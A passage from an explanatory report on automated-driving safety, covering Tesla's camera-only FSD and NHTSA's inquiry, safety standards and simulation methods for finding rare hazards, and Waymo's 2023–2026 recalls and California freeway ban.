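In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers to test driver assistance fully, make its limits clear and stop exaggerating its abilities in advertising. That September, it published draft mandatory safety requirements for these systems. Clearer advertising may persuade drivers to watch the road more closely, but a warning of two to four seconds would still be too short.

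### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar

FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and Musk later explained why in messages to Fred Lambert, the editor of the electric-car news site Electrek. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk agreed that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but said no such radar existed. He thought ordinary radar by then added more noise than information, so cameras alone would be safer.

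This argument has some merit, given the false alarms from soda cans and overhead signs that Tesla described in 2016. If the camera is nearly always right, a car that follows the radar when the two disagree will often brake unnecessarily.

Critics of the decision worry more about the times when the camera is wrong. Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Lambert adds that high-resolution radar is now widely available, which undercuts Musk's original reason. But Lambert overstates Musk's position when he writes that Musk admitted radar and cameras together are safer. Musk said so only of a radar he believed did not exist.

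Both sides can be right about different conditions. In an invented example, suppose a camera misses one stopped car in 10,000 in clear air and one in 10 in strong glare, radar misses one in five in either condition, and 1 percent of encounters happen in glare. In a million encounters, the camera alone would miss about 99 cars in clear air and 1,000 in glare. If the car also braked whenever radar alone detected something, and the sensors failed independently, those misses would fall to about 20 and 200. More than 90 percent of the additional detections would come from the 1 percent of encounters in glare, while radar's false alarms would occur in all conditions.

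Relying more on radar when the camera's view is poor requires software that can recognize a poor view, and NHTSA doubts that FSD can do this. In a car with radar, the software would at least have another way to tell, since a strong radar return where the camera shows nothing suggests that the camera may be failing.

False alarms can also cause harm, though there is some evidence that they have caused little. On July 2, 2026, the day it sent its letter to Tesla, NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). That suggests Tesla could accept somewhat more needless braking to miss fewer obstacles. It does not show how much more, because a more sensitive system would brake more often than those cars did.

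Human drivers had already crashed in the same glare at Rimrock, and a system that sees only as well as they do would have the same problem. This weakens another common defense of camera-only driving, that people manage with two eyes.

NHTSA received an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" during the first phase and has asked for the test records and messages behind it, calling the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Judging by its title, Lambert thinks it almost certainly shows that radar catches hazards that cameras miss.

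NHTSA has asked Tesla for the maximum distances at which Full Self-Driving (FSD) can detect an object and classify it in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. With those distances and the car's stopping distance at different speeds, anyone could calculate the highest speed at which FSD can safely drive in each condition.

### Clear miles and foggy miles

In one of the statements NHTSA asked about, Tesla wrote that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concluded that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare." The total presumably includes miles that people drove themselves. Those miles may have produced useful training images of fog and glare, but they did not test how FSD responds.

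The overall rate for miles driven with FSD on can hide a danger in rare conditions, as can the rate for test miles driven mostly in daylight. Suppose the system drives a billion miles, 1 percent of them in glare, fog or dust. At the human death rate, there would be about 11 deaths in total, with about 0.1 of them expected in the 10 million miles with a poor view. If the system were ten times as dangerous when its view was poor, the expected total would rise from about 11 to 12, a difference nobody could detect in the overall record.

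Driving in clear weather tests some things that matter in fog, such as whether the brakes work and whether the planner responds correctly to a detected car, but it cannot test whether the camera will detect a car in fog.

Calculating a death rate for each type of visibility would require both crashes and miles sorted by visibility. In its letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by model and driving mode, such as FSD or manual, but not by visibility. The crash count may also omit some of the worst crashes because, according to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automatic reporting receives nothing when a crash destroys the car's communication system.

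Tesla could not fill the gap by counting the miles on which its software reported a poor view. If the software failed to detect the glare, as in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, those miles would count as clear. Also, when a system switches off in fog, the driver covers the most dangerous miles, which then count as manual. NHTSA's crash count allows for such handovers by including any crash in which FSD was on at some point in the previous 15 seconds.

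Records from outside the car would be more reliable. The time, the car's position and its heading are enough to calculate whether it was driving into a low sun, and weather stations record fog. Dust would be harder to reconstruct, because a cloud may cover only a short stretch of road for a few minutes.

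## Searching for rare conditions before they cause a crash, 2019 to 2026

Fleets record few miles in fog and even fewer encounters with a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road. Developers who do not want to wait for such scenes have to search for them. Two safety standards now set out how to organize the search and use its results in a safety argument, and researchers have built tools that find rare scenes in recordings or create them in simulation.

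### Known and unknown hazards

ISO's standard on functional insufficiencies, ISO 21448, first appeared in 2019 as a preliminary version for driver assistance. The 2022 edition from ISO covers every level of automation. It groups driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a study for NHTSA, describe the four groups:

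- Known and safe: the developers have thought of the scenario, and the system copes with it.
- Known and unsafe: they have thought of it, but the system cannot cope, for example because the scene exceeds what a sensor can do.
- Unknown and unsafe: nobody has thought of it, and the system would fail.
- Unknown and safe: nobody has thought of it, but the system would cope anyway.

Developers try to find unknown unsafe scenarios, then fix them or keep the car away from them. The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that some unsafe scenarios will probably always remain unknown.

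The standard's main tool is the triggering condition, a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a dangerous reaction by the system. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a radar with too narrow a view. The radar always has this weakness, but it causes no trouble until the car follows a slower vehicle around a curve and detects it late. The slower vehicle on the curve is the triggering condition. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the triggering condition for a missed object includes the object itself and anything that helped hide it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

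### A person walking a bicycle across a dark road

A team following the standard might work through this case as follows. The stages are ISO's, and the details are illustrative.

1. The team specifies what the car should do, which is to yield to anyone in its path on city streets, day and night, at up to 45 mph. A specification that mentioned only people at crosswalks would itself be insufficient.
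2. It identifies the hazard, a failure to slow down for a person in the lane, and sets an acceptable rate for it, perhaps from crash statistics.
3. It looks for weaknesses at each step of perception. The camera records less detail in the dark. The bicycle hides part of the person's legs, so the classifier may choose "bicycle," and the path prediction then expects movement along the lane. The triggering condition is the whole combination of a person on foot, a bicycle, darkness and a crossing away from a crosswalk.
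4. It changes the system or limits its use. It could add training pictures of people pushing things, or keep an object's history when the label changes. It could also lower the speed. If the software recognizes such a person only 25 meters away, takes half a second to respond and brakes at 7 meters per second squared, the car has to stay below about 35 mph.
5. It tests the result. Five walking speeds, five angles, four light levels, six objects to push and three kinds of clothing make 1,800 combinations, so the team would simulate most of them and check a sample on a track with a dummy.
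6. It looks for related hazards that it has not thought of, and continues to watch for them after release.

Some of this information was publicly available. Becker and colleagues drew on the federal database of fatal crashes to compile 210 scenario variables, including people on the road who are hard to see or have no lights. For a hypothetical Level 3 highway system, they identified 59 potential triggering events related to sensors, software and other system limits, and 22 related to misuse. But a list of road conditions would not have revealed that Uber's software erased an object's history each time it relabeled the object. To find that, a team would have had to trace the data through the program or test the program with this kind of pedestrian. The team would also have had to test the whole system, because several weaknesses in Tempe caused harm only in combination.

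In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticize the standard's assumption that a company can write a complete enough specification before deployment. The standard does provide for repeated rounds of discovery, but someone still has to decide when to stop, and the conditions in the unknown group cannot be counted.

### The safety case

UL 4600, a standard published by Underwriters Laboratories in April 2020, requires a company to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces the standard to a conversation at a UL event a month after the Tempe crash.

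ULSE's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) gives a small example in which a car avoids hitting pedestrians by maneuvering around those it detects, or by stopping if it cannot. This rule covers only detected pedestrians, so it might not have protected Herzberg, whom Uber's software never labeled a pedestrian. A sound safety case would also need a claim that the car recognizes people pushing bicycles, with evidence such as how often it misses them at night.

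The standard helps companies notice such gaps with long lists of prompts, ranging from lightning striking a moving car to black tire treads on a freshly paved road. Many people contributed to the lists, so they depend less on one team's imagination. But UL explains that the standard has no pass/fail criteria and sets no acceptable level of risk, and the independent assessor may be an employee of the company. Compliance is therefore stronger evidence of the argument's quality than of the car's safety.

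UL 4600 also requires companies to keep checking the safety case against fleet data, using measures called safety performance indicators. Suppose the case claims that the software changes a pedestrian's label in fewer than one crossing in 10,000. If the rate in the fleet data is one in 500, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) examines whether a chosen set of indicators covers the whole safety case, but even a complete set cannot cover a hazard that the case leaves out.

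### Searching a fleet's recordings

Much of the evidence for a safety case can come from log mining, which means searching recorded drives for unusual events. In Waymo's search of 6.4 million miles, described earlier, Xu and colleagues sorted scenes into 11 groups, including construction, cyclists and debris. They applied rules to automatically generated labels to find events such as a vehicle cutting aggressively across the car's lane, and used Gemini, Google's AI model, to search for rare objects.

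Rules like these can miss the scenes in which perception failed, because they rely on perception software for their labels. A search for pedestrians in Uber's original labels would not have found Herzberg. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) lists similar problems, including missing detections, broken tracks and events that nobody can recognize from objects' positions alone. A company can reduce the problem by reanalyzing recordings with slower, more accurate software, or by searching for signs that don't depend on labels, such as a safety driver suddenly taking over.

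Researchers test these searches on recordings for which they already know the answers. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) contains 10,000 plain-language descriptions of events in 1,000 driving logs. Vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text together, performed poorly on it without adaptation. Such a test measures how well a search finds events that someone has described, but not how many dangerous events nobody thought to describe.

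The software in *World Engine* (2026) finds failures without needing descriptions. It has a driving model plan a path through each recorded scene and flags the scene if that path would hit something or leave the road. This finds a particular model's failures directly, but it assumes that other road users would have moved exactly as they did in the recording. No search can find a scene that the fleet has never encountered, and if the heavy-tail argument is right, most of the remaining risk lies in those scenes.

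### How driving models score on rare scenes

Xu and colleagues turned their search results into a public test of 4,021 clips. For each test scene, a model receives camera images and proposes a path for the next five seconds. Human raters had already scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. If the model's path stays close to one of them, the model gets that path's score. At normal speeds, "close" means within 1 meter sideways and 4 meters lengthwise after three seconds. The score falls as the path moves further away, to a minimum of 4.

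| Model | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Vision-language | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion (refines random paths into plausible ones) | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Vision-language | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Vision-language | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.54 |

All three vision-language models write out their reasoning before choosing a path, but one barely beat a small network that uses only three front cameras. Poutine may lead partly because its training rewarded high scores on this same measure.

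The averages also give little information about how often a model fails badly. Because the minimum score is 4, a model could average 8 by driving acceptably in every scene, or by driving perfectly in two-thirds of them and going completely wrong in the rest. The model never drives the path it proposes, so the test cannot show whether a small early error would lead to a larger one.

### Rebuilding and altering real scenes

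Developers need closed-loop simulation to see the consequences of a model's choices. Nvidia explains that the model acts, the simulated scene changes in response, and the model then receives new sensor data from that scene. A recording cannot provide this new data because it contains only the view from the path the original car took.

World Engine rebuilds each recorded scene in three dimensions from many small colored blobs fitted to the camera and lidar data. It stores moving objects separately from the background, so engineers can move a car or change its path and then produce the view from a new position. Another model varies the behavior of the surrounding traffic, which can turn one near miss into hundreds of versions.

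The rebuilt scenes are most reliable near the original path. *SPVC* (2026), which presents a method for repairing them, notes that existing simulators often produce severe visual errors when the car moves far from that path, and that inserted objects may not match their surroundings. The simulator could therefore cause a perception failure in such a scene. A success could also be misleading if an inserted pedestrian stands out more than a real one would.

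Engineers can also let a program search for the most dangerous changes. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) did this for two end-to-end driving models, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. The researchers copied the part of each model that chooses a path and gave the copy a simple overhead map instead of pictures. A program then adjusted another car's steering and acceleration to cause a collision. It had to fill a grid of different approach angles and timings so that it would not keep finding the same crash. The researchers discarded the 15 percent of attacks that left no safe escape, turned 50 scenes per model into realistic video, and used the videos for further training.

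Training each model on scenes built to make it fail cut SparseDrive's collision rate in simulated tests from 28.0 to 12.2 percent and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5 to 19.2 percent. The tests produced images with a different method from the one used in training, so the models had not merely learned the quirks of one simulator. When DiffusionDrive trained on SparseDrive's scenes, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 percentage points, compared with 18.3 points when it trained on its own. A shared library of edge cases may therefore help less than scenes built for each system, because each system has its own weaknesses.

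Seyam and colleagues also found that DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9 percent of its collisions, so it mostly failed in planning. This doesn't show that perception is solved, because the hazards were vehicles, and a vehicle counted as detected if the model found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 meters. The result provides little evidence of how well the model would detect a person with a bicycle in the dark.

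Gains were less even in *CriticalScenes* (2026), which made training scenes from ordinary recordings. Training on these scenes cut SparseDrive's collision rate from 52.7 to 28.2 percent. A second model, UniAD, improved substantially at predicting safe paths but only modestly at driving them. SparseDrive's initial collision rate was nearly twice as high as in Seyam and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, so these percentages depend heavily on the setup and are not estimates of risk on the road.

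### Scenes from learned world models

A world model is a network that learns from video how scenes usually develop and can generate new ones. Waymo (2026) adapted Google DeepMind's world model, Genie 3, to produce matching camera and lidar data. An engineer can ask in plain language for snow or a different time of day, change the road layout, or start from an ordinary dashcam video. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban street.

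World models can go much further from a recorded path than rebuilt scenes can, but their output is less closely tied to anything real. A generated flooded street may look convincing while the simulated lidar returns from the water are wrong, and a car tested there would be responding to those errors. Waymo published no figures on how closely the generated data match real sensors.

*FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator meant to avoid the mismatch between simulated and real images. It produces no images and instead predicts the internal data that a model's perception software would have passed on. This saves computing time and suits tests of planning, but it seems less suited to discovering new perception failures because the perception software does not process the simulated scene.

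### Recognizing an unfamiliar input

A car could also check for scenes unlike its training data while it drives. A classifier's confidence is a poor guide because a classifier trained to recognize only vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles has to divide its confidence among those labels, and it may label a fallen tree a vehicle with 90 percent confidence. Engineers therefore use other methods, such as training several networks separately and checking whether their outputs differ, measuring how far the network's internal description of a scene lies from those of its training examples, or training a network to reproduce ordinary pictures and looking for places where it fails.

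These methods are best at detecting things that look new, such as an animal the system has never encountered or, perhaps, the legs that the Cruise robotaxi's side camera recorded. They are weaker at detecting unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. For example, a detector might not flag a person pushing a bicycle, because people and bicycles are both common in training data.

False alarms limit what the car can do with a warning. Suppose one scene in 100,000 is both unfamiliar and dangerous, and a detector flags 95 percent of those scenes but also 1 percent of ordinary ones. In a million scenes, it would flag nine or ten dangerous ones and about 10,000 ordinary ones. The car could not brake hard for every flagged scene, but it could slow down a little or save the recording for engineers to review. Saving recordings would also help log mining find scenes that no rule describes.

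To validate a detector, researchers usually leave a type of object out of the training data and count how often the detector flags it. This shows how well the detector handles the types they chose to leave out, but objects that researchers didn't anticipate may be harder to detect.

### Hazards that nobody imagined

The main objection to simulation is that simulated hazards must come from someone's imagination or from data. Cruise's staff thought nobody could have planned for the San Francisco crash, and engineers who think that way will not simulate such a scene.

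Waymo replies that Genie 3 was trained on a huge and varied set of videos, so it can show situations that Waymo's cars have never met. This answers part of the objection, since the knowledge no longer has to come from the fleet. But someone still has to think of an unusual scene, such as an encounter with an elephant, and ask for it. Waymo has also had to recall its software more than once after its cars handled unusual scenes badly on real roads.

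Automated search is a better answer because it can find dangerous combinations that no engineer specified, but it can vary only what engineers let it change. Seyam and colleagues' program controlled one vehicle, so it could find new ways for a car to cut in but not a pedestrian thrown from another car's hood. If most surprises are new combinations of ordinary things, a search that could also vary pedestrians, objects and lighting would find many of them.

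Evidence that success in simulation carries over to the road is thin. World Engine reports the most direct test. Its developers trained a production-scale system on more than 80,000 hours of driving and then on altered rare scenes, which cut collisions by up to 45.5 percent across more than 10,000 simulated scenarios. They then drove it 200 kilometers on real roads without a human having to take over. By the formula used earlier for deaths, that distance is only enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that takeovers happen less than once every 67 kilometers. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the self-driving company Wayve says that early studies of its world model, GAIA-3, closely match real driving results, but this is the company's own account.

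Physical tests of the same scene are more convincing, as when Thatcham ran a track test after Volvo simulated the Tempe crash. Developers could routinely stage a random sample of simulated scenes on a track and count how often the results agree. But agreement on common scenes would not guarantee agreement on rare ones, and some rare scenes, such as a tornado, are impossible to stage.

Regulators have begun to ask for this kind of evidence. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case. Companies must use simulation, track tests and road trials, and their virtual tools must meet "strict credibility criteria," according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless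 vehicles* (2026). They must also monitor and report how their cars perform after deployment, when they may meet hazards that nobody simulated.

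## Waymo's recalls for unusual road scenes, 2023 to 2026

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backwards-facing pickup at an angle across a turn lane and the lane beside it. A Waymo robotaxi hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both robotaxis were empty, and the collisions caused minor damage and no injuries.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States. In February 2024 it said its software had mispredicted the pickup's path because the pickup never pointed in the direction it was moving. It recalled the software in 444 cars.

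Waymo's recalls rarely take cars off the road, because the company owns its whole fleet and updates it remotely, often before reporting the defect to NHTSA. Waymo writes the recall reports itself, and they contain far less detail than an NTSB investigation. But they have to describe the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy, which makes them the best public record of what still goes wrong in a large driverless fleet.

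Two other recalls followed. In May 2024, an empty Waymo pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. The software had given the pole a low "damage score," a measure of how bad it would be to hit an object, and the map did not show the hard edge of the alley. In May 2025, Waymo recalled older software after 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. No one was injured. Chains are hard for lidar to detect because they can hang between its beams. Beams a tenth of a degree apart are 5 centimeters apart at 30 meters.

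### School buses that had not finished

Drivers in the United States generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the lights stop flashing and the arm retracts. In the fall of 2025, some Waymos stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, traces this to two features in combination. The first keeps the car from blocking "priority vehicles," including public buses and school buses, and had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. The second, a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on past the bus to clear the way.

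These cars recognized the school bus, since they slowed or stopped for it. The software then wrongly predicted the bus's next move and prioritized clearing the way over staying still. Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles with the first feature, but those miles provided no evidence about how it would work with predictions introduced later. Koopman described this problem when he warned that any update could invalidate earlier experience.

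The first event Waymo knows of happened on September 22, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the stop arm was still out. An incident in Atlanta that day, possibly the same one, led NHTSA to open an investigation in October. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while analyzing a rise in such events. They released a fix between November 5 and 17, ahead of the normal schedule, and in December the company recalled the software in 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions.

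Waymo added that the sensors could still detect and avoid people while a car was passing a bus. That applies only to people the sensors can detect, and the law exists largely because a bus hides children. A car passing at 20 mph needs nearly 6 meters to stop under hard braking, even if it responds instantly. If a child stepped out from in front of the bus when the car was 4 meters away, the car would hit the child at about 11 mph. According to The Robot Report, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and while the student was still in the road.

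### Whether the school bus repair worked

By late November 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars. The district's lawyer complained that five of them came after Waymo's November 5 letter reassuring the district about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. These five are weak evidence against the repair because not every car had it until November 17.

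Later incidents are harder to explain that way. By January 2026 the district had counted 23 incidents, and its spokesperson said they had continued after the recall (Education Week, 2026). The NTSB opened its own investigation that month. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

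The repair therefore did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update, and the period afterward was much longer. If there were 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 40 in the next 24 school weeks, two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate had fallen by a third. The real numbers are not public because the total is marked confidential in NHTSA's document, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) on the blog Bot Mutiny.

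Waymo believes the November 2025 update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). It also says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a citation usually requires a camera on the bus or a witness.

NHTSA's inquiry is also meant to find out what caused the later incidents. The cause may differ from the one Waymo repaired. For example, a car could also pass a bus because its software failed to detect the stop arm, and new priorities would not fix that.

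### Flooded lanes

On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo came to a stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit that was flooded too deeply to drive through. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed and drove on. Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 cars, including some with its newer, sixth-generation system. It described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

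Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, and puddles are far more common than floods. The two can look alike because a camera or lidar measures the water's surface, not the road underneath. A car that stopped for every large puddle on a 40 mph road would often stop needlessly with traffic behind it. This may be why the software responded less strongly on faster roads, though the filing does not give a reason. A car with a detailed map could in principle estimate the water's depth by comparing the height of its surface with the mapped height of the road.

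Driving into deep water is much more dangerous than stopping needlessly. A needless stop delays traffic and may cause a rear-end crash, but a foot of rushing water can carry away most cars, according to the US National Weather Service, and a passenger in a driverless car cannot steer or brake in time. When the software is unsure of the depth, the car should therefore stop or turn around unless the water is very likely to be shallow. Human drivers often make this mistake too. More than half of US flood drownings happen when someone drives into the water, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

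On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain by changing its maps and weather rules to keep the whole fleet away from fast roads where flooding was likely. This approach doesn't require the software to judge water depth, but it depends on predicting where floods will occur. By mid-June, floods had also led Waymo to suspend service in Atlanta, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). The company was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA told it to describe the remedy in an amended report.

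### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering rides on freeways in November 2025. The next spring, its cars began driving into closed lanes. In the timeline below, events up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as Waymo amended it on July 2. Later events come from press reports of California's decision and Waymo's next recall.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
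| April 11 | In Phoenix, one car drives past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone |
| April 19 | Five more cars do the same in Phoenix |
| From April 20 | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars respond to closures |
| May 18 | In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
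| June 12 | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 systems |
| June 16 to 29 | All the cars receive new software, and freeway driving resumes from June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three more |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

None of the spring events caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. They could still alarm passengers. A Bay Area couple said their Waymo had sped through a construction zone with police behind it (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo called the matter "an area of improvement" and said it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving, in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026).

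### Failing to recognize a closure, or giving it too little weight

Waymo's filing names two causes. Either the software did not recognize the construction zone, or it "inappropriately" gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

The Phoenix events belong to the first kind. Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs and, according to the filing, did not recognize them. Road authorities had planned the work in advance, but a map would have shown the closures only if someone had added them.

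The filing lists both causes for the Bay Area events, joined by "and/or." The seven cars entered the closed lane from the one next to it by passing between the cones. Federal guidelines allow road crews to place cones along a closed lane up to 130 feet (about 40 meters) apart on a 65 mph freeway. Software that treats each cone as a separate obstacle would have plenty of room to drive between them. It has to recognize the row of cones as a barrier and determine which side is closed, because identical cones often mark the edge of an open lane.

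Even software that recognizes the barrier can cross it. Planning software commonly gives each possible path a penalty and picks the path with the lowest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a truck drifts toward the car. Staying in the lane has a penalty of 6, and moving through the cones into a lane that looks empty has a penalty of 4, so the car crosses the cones. Raising the penalty for crossing to 10 would prevent this, but the car would then also stay in its lane when staying had a penalty of 9, even though crossing might be safer. The damage score for the Phoenix utility pole was similarly set too low.

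Recognition failures and wrong priorities need different remedies. Engineers can improve recognition with more examples of closures and with better maps. To correct wrong priorities, they have to judge which hazard is worse, and the new ranking then applies in every scene where the two conflict. The school bus and flood recalls mainly involved wrong priorities, since the cars had detected the bus and the water. In the school bus cases, cars stopped and then set off again, which more training pictures of school buses would not have prevented.

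Waymo's June remedy addressed both causes. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better and give them more weight against other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one, which limits the harm if the first two measures fail. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff help a car that had entered one.

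### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo's cars returned to the freeways on June 25. On November 5, three entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The Waymo briefly went onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

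California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway driving was an "imminent hazard to public safety." It cited repeated entries into construction zones where people were working, which continued despite earlier corrections. From November 11, it barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways for both paid rides and testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). When the order became public on November 17, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars continued to drive on city streets, and it continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

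Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that the one on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. That description is hard to reconcile with the 11 closed-lane incidents Waymo counted in less than six weeks, after a recall for the same behavior. The company also points to its low overall crash rate, which the next section examines.

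The two freeway recalls describe about 24 incidents without a collision, which provides limited reassurance. If 12 percent of such incidents led to a collision, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 24. The incidents also came in groups, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent ones. A collision with a worker on foot at freeway speed would probably be fatal.

On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering what appears to be its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo said its cars could enter such a lane in "unusual circumstances" and continue driving there. The company had no software remedy by the end of November and was relying on the freeway pause.

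The other recall concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo was obeying an officer until something briefly blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The car apparently stopped following the instruction when it could no longer detect the officer, although a signal to stop still applies when a bus passes in between. In the school bus defect, a car also stopped correctly and then set off too soon. Waymo had finished updating the software for this on November 6.

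### The same error in several cars

Waymo's failures often came in groups. Two cars hit the same pickup within minutes, five drove past ramp closures in Phoenix on one day, seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on another, and three entered the closure on Route 101. The RAND calculation leaves out this clustering because it assumes that failures are independent. Statistically, the 13 spring incidents are closer to three independent observations than to 13.

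A confusing closure can also mislead several human drivers. The filing does not include how many people drove into the same lanes, so it is unclear how much of the clustering was due to the software and how much to how the crews marked the road.

Robotaxis may have an advantage here because they are connected, so the first car to enter a closure could warn all the others within seconds. If that car doesn't recognize the closure, a warning has to come from elsewhere, such as a passenger's call, remote staff, or a program that detects a car driving where all other traffic has stopped going. Waymo had added some measures of this kind by June, but three cars still entered the closure on Route 101. They may have been too close together for a warning to help.

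Fixing a problem across a fleet is easier than detecting it. After one car drove into floodwater, Waymo changed the rules for its entire fleet on the same day. No campaign could change how thousands of human drivers respond to a flooded road that quickly. Central control also has risks, because one software release can spread a defect to the whole fleet, as happened with the school bus defect.

### Repairs and the next variant

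Some of Waymo's repairs seem to have lasted, since none of its later recalls involved a towed vehicle, a utility pole or a chain. This is modest evidence, because backwards-towed pickups are rare and the fleet may not have encountered many more of them.

Waymo's cars continued to enter closed freeway lanes after repairs. In April, Waymo worked on closures that cars had entered by a ramp. In May, cars instead entered from the next lane, through the cones. The June software was meant to handle both cases, but cars later entered closed lanes again. The first incident listed in the November recall happened at least 14 weeks after the cars returned to the freeway.

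The June software repair may have been too narrow to cover the traffic break on Interstate 280. According to the amended filing, it improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone." A line of patrol cars holding back traffic on an open freeway would not meet that condition.

A closed lane could be one type of hazard in the heavy tail or hundreds, depending on how well the driver generalizes. A person who understands that crews are working ahead can use that knowledge to interpret a ramp sign, a row of cones, a parked truck with an arrow board or a police car blocking the road. Software may have to learn each of these separately. Waymo's experience in 2026 suggests that its software generalized less than the company expected, although the number of incidents alone cannot show how many closures the cars handled correctly.

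Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. A good test would use closures that played no part in the repair, with different crews, layouts and lighting. Replaying the May and November closures would not prove reliability, because engineers will have built the repair around them. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car enters fewer than one closure in 100, Waymo would need to test about 300 different closures without the car entering any, since repeated passes by the same closure add little evidence.

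Until then, keeping the cars off freeways is Waymo's only remedy that also covers closures nobody has anticipated. It moves the same trips onto city streets, where speeds are lower but the cars encounter many more pedestrians, cyclists and school buses.

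## What driverless miles show about safety, 2023 to 2026

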